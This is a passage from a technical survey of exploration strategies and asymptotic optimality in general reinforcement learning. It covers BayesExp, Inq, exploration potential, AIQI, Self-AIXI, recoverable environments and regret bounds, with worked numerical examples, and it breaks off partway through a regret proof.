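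A sum with a finite expectation is finite with probability one. Since the mixture gives every event at least w(μ) times its true probability, the sum of G∗ is also finite with probability one in the true environment. Call it C. By step t there have been fewer than C/εₜ bursts, each at most Hₜ(εₜ) steps long (if the horizon never shrinks), so the share of time spent exploring is at most about

C · Hₜ(εₜ) / (εₜ · t)

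This goes to zero if Hₜ(εₜ)/εₜ grows more slowly than t.

The argument requires a prior with finite entropy, although Leike's statement of the theorem does not list this condition. AIXI's usual prior, in which the weight of ν is proportional to 2^(−K(ν)), has infinite entropy because its weights decrease too slowly. On any computable list of distinct environments, the n-th has weight at least 1/(n · (log n)²), up to a constant factor. A steeper prior such as 2^(−2K(ν)) has finite entropy and still gives more weight to environments with shorter programs.

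### Why exploiting is safe between bursts

When BayesExp exploits, G∗ is at most εₜ, so no policy offers more information than that. The true environment's share of the sum that defines G is therefore also at most εₜ, which means that KL(μ, ξ) ≤ εₜ/w(μ | h) under every policy. Pinsker's inequality, a standard link between the two measures of distance, then gives

D(μ, ξ) ≤ √(0.35 · εₜ / w(μ | h))

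for the forecasts over the next Hₜ(εₜ) steps. The posterior weight of μ stays above some positive number with probability one, so this distance goes to zero.

This agreement holds for all policies at once, whereas the Blackwell–Dubins theorem gives it only for the policy the agent follows. The best policy for μ therefore has almost the same value in the mixture as in μ, and so does the Bayes-optimal policy. Since the Bayes-optimal policy has the highest value in the mixture, it is nearly optimal in μ too. For example, if μ has a posterior weight of 0.05 and εₜ is 0.0001, the distance is at most 0.026 and the Bayes-optimal policy falls short of the optimum by at most 0.053.

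However, BayesExp may begin a burst a few steps later, and that possibility lowers its current value. A burst is likely to bring information, and only a finite amount is available, so the share of steps at which a burst is likely to begin within the next horizon also goes to zero.

### What the theorem guarantees

BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in any countable class that contains the true environment, even if the environments are stochastic. Leike's statement of this result, which he credits to Lattimore, requires that Hₜ(ε) never decrease as t grows and that Hₜ(εₜ)/εₜ grow more slowly than t. Under these conditions, the time average of the gap between the optimal value and the agent's value goes to zero with probability one.

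Suitable thresholds exist whenever the horizon for each fixed ε grows more slowly than t. With geometric discounting, εₜ = 1/√t works. But εₜ = 1/t falls too fast, because Hₜ(εₜ)/εₜ is then t times the horizon, and the theorem no longer bounds the time spent exploring.

With γₜ = 1/(t(t+1)), the horizon is proportional to t and no choice of thresholds satisfies the condition. A better proof could not extend BayesExp's guarantee to this case, because BayesExp can be implemented without random choices and no deterministic policy is weakly optimal in all computable environments when the horizon grows this fast. Thompson sampling needs no such condition, but its guarantee is optimality in mean.

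Weak optimality does imply something about expected values. The running average of the gap always lies between 0 and 1, so if it goes to zero with probability one, its expectation does too:

(E[d₁] + E[d₂] + … + E[dₜ]) / t → 0

The share of steps at which the expected gap exceeds 0.1, or any other positive number, therefore also goes to zero.

Full optimality in mean requires the expected gap to become small at every late step. No one has proved this for BayesExp, and it is false for the class of all computable environments. Take again the environment in which *up* gives 1/2 and *down* gives 0, with γ = 0.9. If BayesExp eventually stopped going down three times in a row, the gap would be more than 1/5 at every later step in the changed environment where such a run unlocks a reward of 1. That would contradict weak optimality, so BayesExp must keep making such runs forever, even where *down*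 never gives a reward, and the gap is more than 1/8 at the start of each run.

Since the agent and this environment are both deterministic, the expected gap equals the actual gap and doesn't go to zero. A deterministic agent in this class therefore can't be both weakly optimal and optimal in mean. Inq avoids the conflict by exploring at random, with a probability that depends on the information available.

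### A finite class and a test for disagreement

The theorem for countable classes does not bound the number of bad steps. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) gives such a bound for a version of BayesExp whose class contains only K environments. Discounting is geometric, and values are unnormalised, with a maximum of 1/(1−γ), so for γ = 0.9 an error of ε = 0.1 is a normalised gap of 0.01.

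The agent gives every environment a prior weight of 1/K and plans its bursts over d = ln(ε(1−γ)/12)/ln γ steps. It considers only policies that are optimal for the mixture or for an environment it has not yet discarded.

1. Among these policies and the remaining environments, it finds the pair π and ν for which the forecasts of ν and the mixture over the next d steps are furthest apart in total variation distance.
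2. If this distance is above ε(1−γ)/4, it follows π for d steps. Otherwise it follows the Bayes-optimal policy for one step.
3. For each environment, it adds up the squares of the distances between that environment's forecasts and the mixture's, under the policies that it has followed. It discards an environment when the total exceeds ln(4K/δ²), where δ is the permitted probability of failure.

The last rule compares an environment's forecasts with the mixture's rather than directly with what happened. This works because the mixture soon predicts about as well as the true environment. Lattimore and Hutter prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ/2, the total for the true environment never exceeds the limit, so an environment that disagrees with the mixture enough to exceed it must be false.

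For K = 100 and δ = 0.05, the limit is ln 160,000, or about 11.98. If an environment's forecasts are at a distance of 0.5 from the mixture's in each burst, the agent discards it after 48 bursts. But with ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, a distance barely above 0.0025 is enough to start a burst. At that distance, it can take 1.9 million bursts to discard one environment and up to 192 million to discard all 100.

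### The number of bad steps

With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the agent's value is more than ε below the optimum at no more than

416 · K · d / (ε²(1−γ)²) · ln(4K/δ²)

steps. Such a limit on the number of bad steps, valid with high probability in every environment of the class, is a *sample-complexity bound*. Since d is roughly 1/(1−γ) times a logarithm, it grows in proportion to K/(ε²(1−γ)³), up to logarithmic factors.

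For K = 100, ε = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, d is 67.3 and the bound is

416 · 100 · 67.3 / (0.01 · 0.01) · 11.98 ≈ 3.4 · 10¹¹

At one step per second, that would take more than 10,000 years. The optimistic agent's bound for 100 deterministic environments, with the same γ and ε, was about 4,560 steps. The bounds differ so much because it takes many trials to tell apart two nearly equal probabilities, while one contradictory observation is enough to rule out a deterministic environment.

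The bursts account for 16 of the 416 parts, or about 1.3 · 10¹⁰ steps. The other 400 parts cover steps at which the agent exploits but has a substantial chance of starting a burst within the next d steps. Lattimore and Hutter say a more careful choice of constants would roughly halve the total.

The agent can learn much faster if its environments are easy to tell apart. Lattimore and Hutter consider K bandits with K arms each and γ = 0. In the k-th bandit, arm k wins with probability 1/2 and every other arm wins with probability 1/2 − Δₖ. With 100 arms, margins Δₖ of 0.4 and δ = 0.05, their bound is about 26,000 bad steps, while the general formula with ε = 0.1 gives about 50 million. The algorithm is the same in both cases because it doesn't use the constant 416.

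### A class in which every agent errs often

No agent can do much better in every class. To show this, Lattimore and Hutter construct K environments with a safe action that always gives 1/2 and a risky one that gives 1 or 0. In environment k, the risky action is slightly worse than the safe one until step k · L, for some large L, and slightly better from then on. (Their printed formula has the sign reversed, but only this direction makes testing costly.)

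Every L steps, the agent has to test whether the risky action has improved. The safe action gives no information about this, so each test requires on the order of ln(K/δ)/ε² trials of the risky one. In environment K, the risky action stays worse through all K − 1 tests, so every trial is an error. With K = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 760 trials per test and about 75,000 in all.

Two changes bring in the dependence on γ. The consequences of a choice last for about 1/(1−γ) steps, which makes small differences in probability matter more. The agent also waits about 1/(1−γ) steps before each choice takes effect, and a policy that is about to choose wrongly counts as an error at every one of these steps. The resulting lower bound matches the upper bound up to constants and a factor of about ln(1/(ε(1−γ))).

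For the values above, the lower bound is 5 · 10⁷ steps times an unspecified constant. A large part of the 3.4 · 10¹¹ may therefore come from the proof rather than the difficulty of the problem.

An ordinary bandit is easier because its arms don't change, so the number of errors needs to grow only in proportion to K, rather than K · ln K as it does here. Lattimore and Hutter also point out that BayesExp does not reach the best possible bound in every class.

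### MERL and infinite classes

BayesExp improved on MERL, the agent from *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013). MERL looks for the two remaining environments between which the value of some policy differs most. If the difference is more than ε/4, MERL follows that policy for one horizon and compares the rewards it receives with both environments' predictions. Otherwise it follows the best policy for the first environment on its list. It discards an environment when the accumulated difference between predicted and actual rewards is larger than chance would explain.

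The bound for MERL also grows in proportion to K/(ε²(1−γ)³) up to logarithms, but with much larger constants. For the values used above, it is about 6 · 10¹⁶ steps, more than 100,000 times the bound for BayesExp. MERL ignores observations, so it needs a long series of rewards to distinguish two environments whose rewards differ slightly, even if they show screens of different colours. BayesExp can tell them apart by the screen.

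Lattimore and colleagues extend the result to some infinite classes. They define the distance between two environments as the largest difference in value, over all policies and histories. If the class is compact under this distance, a finite number of balls of radius ε covers it, and that number replaces K in the bound for errors above 2ε. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, about 50 balls are enough for an arm with an unknown probability of winning, because changing the probability by 0.01 changes the value by 0.1.

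For Markov decision processes, this method gives a bound that grows exponentially with the number of states, while the bounds for specialised algorithms grow at most quadratically. Observing one transition gives information about a large part of the class at once, which a bound based on the number of environments does not reflect.

Without compactness, there may be no uniform bound. For example, the class of all computable environments contains, for every string of n bits, an environment that rewards the agent for guessing the next bit of that string. Averaged over all 2ⁿ strings, any agent guesses wrong half the time, so for some string its expected number of errors is at least n/2. Since n can be any number, no single bound on errors holds for the whole class. An agent can still eventually succeed in each environment, which is why the theorem for the countable version of BayesExp is only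 asymptotic.

A low number of errors is also not always a good sign. Lattimore and colleagues note that in some classes the surest way to make few errors is to jump into a trap, after which no action can be suboptimal. MERL does not do this, so it scores badly in such classes, which they attribute to a flaw in the criterion rather than in the agent.

### Is pure exploration irrational?

Sunehag and Hutter call BayesExp irrational because it may try an option whose best case is worse than another option's worst case. For example, it may try an option with a return between 0 and 0.3 when another has a return between 0.7 and 0.8.

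The countable version of BayesExp explores an option even when it already knows that another is better. Suppose it knows that the second option gives a reward of 0.75, while the first gives a fixed reward that is equally likely to be 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. Trying the first option gains 2 bits of information, so BayesExp starts a burst of exploration as soon as its threshold is below 2 bits. It gives up at least 0.45 units of reward for information that can never change its choice.

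The finite version doesn't have this fault. It considers only policies that are optimal for the mixture or for some remaining environment, and none of these ever takes the first option. MERL doesn't have the fault either. Its published algorithm searches only among policies that are optimal in one of its environments, even though MERL seems to explore wherever those environments disagree most. It would not test an option worth at most 0.3 if another were certain to give 0.9.

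BayesExp can also be right to follow a policy that looks hopeless. Suppose the room with 1,000 levers also has a safe option worth 0.5, and the sign now takes 30 steps to read. With γ = 0.9, reading the sign and then pulling the right lever has a value of 0.9³⁰, or about 0.04. By Sunehag and Hutter's rule, the agent should ignore this policy because its best case is far below the 0.5 that the safe option guarantees.

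Yet the policy earns 1 at every step once the agent has read the sign. With γ = 0.99, its value is 0.74. An agent that plans with γ = 0.9 on behalf of a designer whose γ is 0.99 should therefore read the sign. Sunehag and Hutter defend optimism because real agents plan over too short a horizon. In a 44-step burst of BayesExp, the agent has time to read the sign and gives up at most 22 units of reward. An optimistic agent would try about 500 levers on average, giving up about 250 units.

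The rule therefore holds only if the inferior option reveals nothing about the others, unlike in the linear bandits that Lattimore and Szepesvári studied.

The objection is still right that BayesExp wastes some exploration, because it values a bit of information about a worthless option as much as a bit about the best one. *Exploration Potential* (Leike, 2016) proposes a measure of exploration that takes rewards into account and uses it to state a necessary and sufficient criterion for asymptotic optimality. An agent therefore doesn't need complete information to be asymptotically optimal. The extra exploration does give BayesExp a guarantee for all computable stochastic environments, provided that the horizon grows slowly and the prior has finite entropy.

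## Convergence with probability one: Inq and later agents

BayesExp is only weakly optimal, because its value drops well below the optimum whenever it begins a burst of exploration. A randomised agent can avoid such drops by letting its probability of exploring go to zero while still exploring infinitely often. Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, does this in all computable environments.

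### Why a fixed schedule fails

The simplest schedule, taking an exploratory action at step t with probability 1/t, gives too little exploration when a test takes several steps in a row. The agent completes a three-step test from step t with probability about 1/t³. These probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability one the agent completes only finitely many such tests. A schedule of 1/ln t solves this, because (1/ln t)^m has an infinite sum over t for every fixed test length m.

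Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent exploring with probability 1/t may miss an opportunity that appears only once every 2^t steps, and that a schedule that decays more slowly can miss still rarer events. Suppose a door to a permanently higher reward opens only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The agent's chances of trying it are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which leaves a 29% chance that it never does. An agent exploring with probability 1/ln t would eventually go through this door. But if the door opens only at steps 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, each the square of the one before, that agent has a 12% chance of never trying it.

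For every exploration schedule that goes to zero, some sequence of openings is so rare that the agent keeps missing them. Each missed opening creates a large gap between the optimal value and the agent's value, so the agent is not strongly optimal. With a constant exploration rate, the agent would eventually catch every opening, but it would lose reward to random actions forever.

### How Inq explores

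Inq's probability of exploring depends on how much it expects to learn, not on a fixed schedule. At each step it usually takes the Bayes-optimal action, but it may instead take an action from an *expedition*, a plan for m steps that maximises the expected information gain. It considers expeditions of every length m, including those that would have begun up to m − 1 steps earlier.

Let Gₘ(h) be the highest expected information gain that any m-step plan offers after history h. At step t, Inq takes the action prescribed by the m-step expedition from k steps ago with probability

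ρₜ(m, k) = min{ 1/(m²(m+1)), η · Gₘ(hₜ₋ₖ) }

where η is a positive constant. The cap 1/(m²(m+1)) keeps the total at or below 1. For each length m there are m possible starting points, which together contribute at most 1/(m(m+1)), and 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + … = 1.

In the example with a safe option and an unknown one that is good with probability 0.05, trying the unknown option yields 0.286 bits of information. With η = 1, the one-step expedition alone makes Inq try it with probability 0.286 at every step, so on average Inq first tries it within four steps. If the option is bad, new expeditions offer no information, but Inq may still follow a few that began before the trial. It loses less than 1 unit of reward on average, compared with 22 for the Thompson-sampling agent.

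If the rarely open door is an unknown option of this kind, Inq tries it with probability at least 0.286 whenever it opens, however long the wait between openings. This random exploration also lets Inq be strongly optimal, which Lattimore and Hutter proved no deterministic policy can be. Their proof changes the environment after the last step at which a deterministic policy makes a certain run of moves. If the changed environment is the true one, its posterior weight does not vanish, so Inq continues to expect information from that run and, with probability one, eventually makes it.

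Inq does not commit to an expedition in advance, so to complete one of m steps it has to choose the same expedition at random m times in a row. From any given step, the chance of completing a three-step expedition is therefore at most 1/46,656, unless another expedition or the Bayes-optimal policy happens to prescribe the same actions. Cohen and colleagues concede that this may seem inefficient, but if an agent did commit to long expeditions, its value would fall sharply infinitely often.

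In the counterexample to Thompson sampling, Inq also goes out from time to time. But when it is halfway out at a late time, it almost certainly turns back, which is the best policy there, whereas the Thompson-sampling agent goes further.

Inq's exploration fades slowly, however. With η = 1, if the best expedition of every length gains only a millionth of a bit, Inq still explores on about 1.5% of steps. Two thirds of this exploration comes from expeditions of 100 steps or more, whose probabilities are still at their caps.

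### Why the gap closes

Cohen and colleagues proved that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including stochastic ones, if its horizon is bounded. The horizon is bounded if, for each ε, some fixed number of steps covers all but a fraction ε of the remaining discount weight at every age, as under geometric discounting. The proof, like the one for BayesExp, uses a prior with finite entropy.

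The proof first shows that each exploration probability goes to zero. Write ρ for ρₜ(m, 0). From step t, Inq completes the m-step expedition with probability at least ρᵐ, and the expedition's expected gain is at least ρ/η. So Inq expects to gain at least ρᵐ⁺¹/η over these m steps. The expected gains over non-overlapping stretches of m steps add up to at most the entropy of the prior, Ent(w). There are m ways to divide time into such stretches, hence

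E_ξ[ρ₁(m, 0)ᵐ⁺¹ + ρ₂(m, 0)ᵐ⁺¹ + …] ≤ m · η · Ent(w)

In a particular environment μ, the bound is at most 1/w(μ) times as large. Since the sum is finite with probability one, its terms go to zero.

For a prior entropy of 2 bits and η = 1, the expected number of steps at which the one-step expedition has a probability of at least 0.1 is at most 200. For a 44-step expedition, whose probability is capped at 1/87,120, the bound on the expected number of steps at that cap is about 2 · 10²²⁴. Shorter expeditions may reveal the same information much sooner, but the proof does not guarantee this.

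The total exploration probability also goes to zero. Expeditions of 100 steps or more contribute at most 1/100 in total, and the shorter ones contribute a finite number of terms that each go to zero. The same argument works with any other number in place of 100.

The cap is constant for a fixed m, so ρ can go to zero only if Gₘ does. When no m-step plan offers much information, the mixture's forecasts for the next m steps are nearly correct under every policy, by the same inequality as for BayesExp. If m is the effective horizon for a small ε, the Bayes-optimal policy is therefore nearly optimal in the true environment, and Inq almost always follows it. For example, if Inq explores with probability 0.0001 at each step, it follows the Bayes-optimal policy for 44 steps in a row with probability 99.6%.

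This last argument requires a bounded horizon, because correct forecasts for any fixed number of steps do not imply correct forecasts for a number of steps that grows with the agent's age. Cohen and colleagues suspect that Inq fails under a growing horizon. They also suspect, more tentatively, that no agent with such a horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments.

The environments that Lattimore and Hutter used against deterministic agents with a horizon proportional to their age do not settle this. There, an agent may have to take an inferior action from step t to step 2t to unlock a higher reward. A randomised agent could test for this reward starting at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on. It would divide the test that starts at step 2ʲ into about √(ln j) equal parts and decide at random before each part whether to continue, and would complete the whole test with probability 1/j.

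These probabilities have an infinite sum, so the agent completes infinitely many tests with probability one. But the parts take up a shrinking share of its horizon, and the chance of continuing to another part also goes to zero, so the possible loss from testing vanishes. A randomised agent can therefore be strongly optimal in this family of environments, but the general question is open.

### Exploration potential

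Inq, like BayesExp, values information about a worthless option as much as information about a promising one. Leike defined *exploration potential* to measure only the uncertainty that matters for reward:

EP(h) = Σ w(ν | h) · |V∗(ν, h) − V(π∗(ν), ξ, h)|

Here π∗(ν) is the optimal policy for ν. Each term compares what this policy would earn in ν with what the agent expects it to earn under the mixture. The result lies between 0 and 1, and the agent can compute it without knowing the true environment.

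Suppose an agent can choose between an option with a known reward of 0.75 and another whose fixed reward is equally likely to be 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. Trying the second option would give the agent 2 bits of information, but the exploration potential is zero because the best policy is the same in all four cases and the agent already knows its value. In the example where the unknown option is good with probability 0.05, the exploration potential is 0.05 · (1 − 0.05) = 0.0475. It stays at that value forever if a Bayes-optimal agent always chooses the safe option, but trying the unknown option once reduces it to zero.

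Low exploration potential implies that the Bayes-optimal policy is good. Write π_ξ for that policy. Its gap in the true environment satisfies

V∗(μ, h) − V(π_ξ, μ, h) ≤ [V∗(ξ, h) − V(π_ξ, μ, h)] + EP(h)/w(μ | h)

To see why, note that μ's own term in the sum is at most EP(h). The agent therefore misjudges the value of the best policy for μ by at most EP(h)/w(μ | h), and π_ξ is at least as good as that policy under the mixture. The bracket is the agent's error about the value of π_ξ, which goes to zero if the agent follows π_ξ. An agent can become optimal by exploring until EP approaches zero and gradually switching to π_ξ. It has to switch because an agent that explored forever could collect little reward even with EP near zero.

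Leike also proves a converse. If every environment has a *strongly unique* optimal policy, then the exploration potential of an agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean goes to zero in probability. Strong uniqueness means that no policy can approach the optimal value while continuing to act differently from the optimal one. The agent's behaviour then converges to the optimal policy, and it learns to predict the value of its own behaviour.

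This converse can fail when there are ties. Suppose the left arm always gives 1, and the right arm either always gives 1 or always gives 0, with equal probability. An agent that always pulls left is optimal in both cases. But if π∗(ν) pulls right when both arms give 1, the exploration potential stays at 0.25. The class of all computable environments contains such ties, so the criterion is sufficient there but not necessary.

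Vanishing information gain is not necessary even without ties, as the option worth at most 0.3 shows. Leike illustrates this with a three-armed bandit whose noisy rewards have means of 0.6, 0.5 and −1. All three arms are equally informative, so an agent that maximises information gain pulls the third arm in a constant share of steps, although logarithmically many pulls would be enough. An alternative measure, information gain about the optimal policy, is also necessary and sufficient, but it is not measured in units of reward, so it is harder to weigh against the reward lost by exploring.

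In his experiments, Leike tracked exploration potential in a bandit whose four arms win with probabilities 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4:

- A strategy that always pulls the best arm hardly reduces exploration potential, because it learns nothing about the other arms.
- Thompson sampling, pulling the arms in rotation, and mostly pulling the apparently best arm with occasional random pulls all continue to reduce it, the last less effectively.
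- OCUCB, an optimistic algorithm that knows in advance how long the experiment will last, stops exploring around step 700.

He also tested MinEP, an algorithm that always takes the action expected to leave the lowest exploration potential. After 10,000 steps its regret was lower than that of UCB1, a standard optimistic algorithm, but higher than that of Thompson sampling and OCUCB.

In the room with 1,000 levers, MinEP would read the sign, because that reduces exploration potential from 0.999 to zero, while pulling one lever reduces it only to 0.998 on average. But Leike warns that MinEP generally does not exploit well in more complex environments such as Markov decision processes. In a bandit, testing a promising arm usually also earns a good reward, but in other environments an agent may have to leave a rewarding place to learn more. Exploration potential is therefore more useful as a measure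 of how much an agent has left to learn than as the agent's goal.

### AIQI: predicting returns instead of environments

All the agents so far keep a model of the environment. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Yegon Kim and Juho Lee describe AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), which has no such model. AIQI predicts the *return* of each available action, which is the discounted reward over the next H steps, and usually takes the action with the highest expected return. With a small fixed probability τ, it picks an action at random instead. It does not simulate possible futures or plan ahead.

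AIQI predicts with a Bayes mixture over *return-predictors*, which are rules that give a probability for each possible return after any history and action. It rounds returns down to a multiple of 1/M, so only M values are possible. It learns an action's return only H steps later, so it rotates through N separate mixtures, with N at least H. With N = 104, for example, the mixture it uses at step 1,000 learns from the returns at steps 896, 792, 688 and so on, which are all complete by then.

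The guarantee requires a *grain of truth*, meaning that the classes of return-predictors must contain the one that correctly describes AIQI's returns in the true environment. This condition is circular, because these returns depend on AIQI's future actions, which depend on its predictions. Kim and Lee show that reflective oracles can satisfy it. These oracles also extend Thompson sampling to environments containing other agents.

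Under this condition, AIQI is *strongly asymptotically ε-optimal*. With probability one, the gap between the optimal value and AIQI's value eventually stays below any number greater than ε. The designer can choose any positive ε but must set the parameters to match. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, a random action at one step in 1,000, M = 1,000, H = 66 and N = 104 suffice. By Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically ε-optimal for an ε below 1/4.

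The constant exploration rate gives every action sequence of a given length a fixed minimum probability. As AIQI's forecasts become accurate along its own path, they therefore eventually become accurate for every other short plan too. With two actions and the parameters above, however, the proof requires forecasts accurate to about one part in 10¹²⁹, and it does not establish when they reach that accuracy.

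AIQI's loss from random exploration never disappears. If one option always gives 0.5 and the other 0, AIQI with τ = 0.001 picks the worse one at random once in 2,000 steps on average. It therefore loses about 250 units of reward per million steps, however long it has been learning. Inq's average loss per step goes to zero in the same situation. AIQI may also permanently overlook an improvement worth less than ε. A designer who lowers ε must also lower τ, which makes tests of longer plans much rarer.

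Kim and Lee extend the theorem only to discount functions that fall faster than some geometric one, so AIQI does not solve the problem of growing horizons either. They also apply it to several interacting AIQI agents. If each agent has a grain of truth, their policies eventually form an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could gain more than ε by changing its own policy.

Because it has no model of the environment, AIQI also learns less from data that another policy has generated. Kim and Lee construct a task in which the agent earns a reward of 1 at the end of each episode if it has chosen action 1 throughout. It earns a smaller reward, say 0.3, if it begins with another action, and nothing if it begins with action 1 but later deviates.

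Suppose the other policy, after beginning with action 1, completes the sequence only 15% of the time. AIQI learns from the resulting data that beginning with action 1 earns 0.15 on average, so it prefers the option that earns 0.3. An agent with a correct model of the task would see that it could complete the sequence itself and earn 1.

### Self-AIXI

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, is halfway between AIXI and AIQI. It has a mixture over environments and a second mixture over policies, which it uses to predict its own future actions. It chooses the action with the highest value, assuming it will then behave as predicted.

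Such an agent can remain wrong about itself even if it knows its environment perfectly. Suppose it earns 1/2 at every step at home. Going out earns nothing for one step and leads to a halfway point. From there, going further earns 1 at every step forever, while turning back earns nothing for another step and leads home. With γ = 0.9, staying home is worth 0.5, and going out is worth 0.9 if the agent then goes further but only 0.405 if it turns back. The agent therefore stays home if it thinks it has less than a 19% chance of going further. It would in fact go further from the halfway point, but it never learns this because it never gets there.

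The original proof that Self-AIXI becomes optimal relied on an assumption called "off-policy sensibility", which rules out such cases. Kim and Lee call this assumption ad hoc and credit Cole Wyeth with pointing out that the original proof makes unjustified assumptions.

They replace off-policy sensibility with random exploration at a constant rate. In the example, a random action eventually takes the agent to the halfway point, and from there it goes further. They prove that this version of Self-AIXI is asymptotically ε-optimal, with ε depending on the exploration rate, if the agent's two mixtures include the true environment and its own policy. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* applies reflective oracles to Self-AIXI to meet this kind of requirement.

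## Sublinear regret when mistakes can be repaired

Regret also includes the reward an agent lost before it began to act near-optimally, so asymptotic optimality implies low regret only if the agent can repair its earlier mistakes.

### Heaven and hell

The earlier example of a fatal first action and its mirror image is known as *heaven and hell*. Leike takes it from Hutter's 2005 book. Every policy has linear regret in at least one of the two environments. No learning method helps, because the agent can only find out which environment it is in by taking an action it cannot undo.

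*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) points out that all earlier guarantees of sublinear regret in Markov decision processes rely on assumptions that rule out mistakes that cannot be repaired. Some assume that the environment periodically returns the agent to a starting state, and others assume that the agent can reach any state from any other. A less obvious way to avoid the problem is to compare the agent only with the best continuation of its own past, as asymptotic optimality does. The paper instead lets the agent ask for help.

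### Recoverability

Leike and colleagues assume instead that the value lost through a bad past shrinks to nothing. Let π∗ be the optimal policy for the true environment μ, and let

cₜ = max over π of | E[V∗(μ, hₜ) | π∗] − E[V∗(μ, hₜ) | π] |

Here E[… | π] is the expectation over the histories that π produces in μ before step t. The environment is *recoverable* if cₜ goes to zero. In words, one agent has acted optimally from the start and another has acted as badly as possible until step t. If both act optimally from then on, their expected values must be almost the same when t is large.

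In the heaven-and-hell environment, cₜ is 1 at every step after the first. In a bandit it is always 0, because earlier pulls do not affect later rewards.

An environment can be recoverable without being ergodic, because recoverability depends on value rather than on which states the agent can reach. Leike calls a process *ergodic* if every policy gets from any state to any other in finite expected time, and *weakly communicating* if some policy does. A house with two equally rewarding rooms and a one-way door between them is neither, since the agent can never go back. It is still recoverable, because the agent loses no reward by going through the door.

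### Why a fixed horizon makes recovery hard

Suppose an agent starts at home, where it gets a reward of 1/2 at every step. A garden ten steps away gives 1 at every step, and the path between them gives nothing. The agent can walk in either direction at any time, so the process is weakly communicating and contains no trap.

With γ = 0.9, walking to the garden has a value of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so the optimal policy is to stay at home, which has a value of 1/2. An agent already in the garden has a value of 1. This difference never shrinks, so the environment is not recoverable.

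The regret is linear too, even for an agent that knows the environment perfectly. In 1,000 steps it earns 500 at home, while a policy that goes straight to the garden earns 990. A more patient agent with γ = 0.99 would make this walk, but not a 69-step walk, since 0.99⁶⁹ is just below 1/2.

Under geometric discounting, a repair that takes ten steps costs the same share of the remaining value at every age. For cₜ to go to zero, repairs would have to become ever faster or ever less costly. Leike and colleagues therefore call recoverability a very strong assumption in this case, and note that even weakly communicating partially observable decision processes can violate it. (In a partially observable process, the agent sees only signals that depend on a hidden state.)

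A growing horizon removes the difficulty. Leike and colleagues suggest a discount function from Lattimore's thesis:

γₜ = e^(−√t) / √t

The remaining weight is Γₜ ≈ 2e^(−√t). To find the effective horizon, set Γₜ₊ₕ/Γₜ = ε and write L = −ln ε. Then √(t + h) = √t + L, and squaring both sides gives

Hₜ(ε) ≈ 2L√t + L²

For ε = 0.01 and t = 10,000, the horizon is 921 + 21 = 942 steps. The formula printed in the 2016 paper and Leike's thesis lacks the factor 2 and gives only 482 steps, after which about 9% of the weight remains. The horizon grows to about 9,200 steps at t = 1,000,000, but that is a smaller share of the steps taken so far.

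With this discount function, an agent still at home at step 100 has a value 0.39 below that of an agent in the garden. The difference falls to 0.05 at step 10,000 and to 0.005 at step 1,000,000, so the environment is recoverable. An agent that knows the environment stays at home for the first 60 steps and then sets out. It earns 30 units less than an agent that left at once, but loses no more after that. Leike and colleagues state that every weakly communicating partially observable process with finitely many states is recoverable under any discount function whose horizon grows without limit.

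### Value-stable environments

Eight years earlier, Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, had looked for environments where mistakes can be repaired, without discounting rewards. They consider the average reward over an agent's whole life and call an environment *value-stable* if an agent can recover quickly from any past.

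They explain this by comparing two people, A and B. A takes k possibly bad actions and then learns what the environment is, while B acts optimally throughout. In a value-stable environment, A can from then on collect as much reward as B, except for a loss that grows more slowly than k. For example, suppose a machine needs √k steps of repair after k steps of misuse, so 10,000 steps of misuse require 100 steps of repair. This environment is value-stable because √k grows more slowly than k. It would not be value-stable if the repair took k steps.

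Ryabko and Hutter use "recoverable" in a weaker sense than Leike and colleagues. They require only that an agent can still reach the best long-run average, however slowly, after any finite history. The machine with k steps of repair meets this condition.

They prove that for any countable class of value-stable environments, a single policy achieves the best possible long-run average reward in all of them. In the deterministic case, the policy acts on the first environment on its list that fits the history until its average reward is close to the best achievable there. It then acts on another environment in which a higher average should be possible. If it doesn't reach that average, it rejects the environment and tries the next. If it does, it returns to the first environment and keeps alternating between the two, requiring a closer match each time, until the evidence contradicts one of them.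 Once the policy has settled on the true environment, it continues to test others, but value stability keeps the reward lost to each test small compared with the time the policy has been running.

The √k machine shows how the two conditions differ. With γₜ = e^(−√t)/√t, a repair of √t steps always loses the agent about 39% of the remaining value, because the horizon also grows in proportion to √t. The environment is therefore value-stable but not recoverable in the sense of Leike and colleagues. With γₜ = 1/(t(t+1)), the horizon grows in proportion to t, so the fraction lost to a repair tends to zero and the environment is recoverable. Whether an environment is recoverable therefore depends partly on how far ahead the agent looks.

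### From a closing gap to low regret

The theorem of Leike and colleagues makes three assumptions about the discount function:

- (a) Every γₜ is positive.
- (b) γₜ never increases.
- (c) For every ε, the horizon Hₜ(ε) grows more slowly than t.

If the environment is also recoverable and the agent is asymptotically optimal in mean in it, then the agent's regret Rₘ is sublinear.

The proof compares the agent's policy π with the policy π′ that earns the most in the first m steps. Let xₜ be the expected reward of π′ at step t minus that of π, so that Rₘ = x₁ + … + xₘ. Let gₜ be the discounted version of this difference:

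gₜ = (γₜxₜ + γₜ₊₁xₜ₊₁ + …) / Γₜ = E[V(π′, μ, hₜ) | π′] − E[V(π, μ, hₜ) | π]

The two policies have led to different histories, so their values are not directly comparable. Recoverability solves this problem. Each policy's expected optimal value at step t is within cₜ of that of π∗, so the two are within 2cₜ of each other. The value of π′ is at most the optimal value after its own history, and the value of π is below the optimal value after its own history by the gap dₜ. Hence

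gₜ ≤ 2cₜ + E[dₜ]

Both terms go to zero, so from some step t₀ on, gₜ is below any chosen ε, whatever m is.

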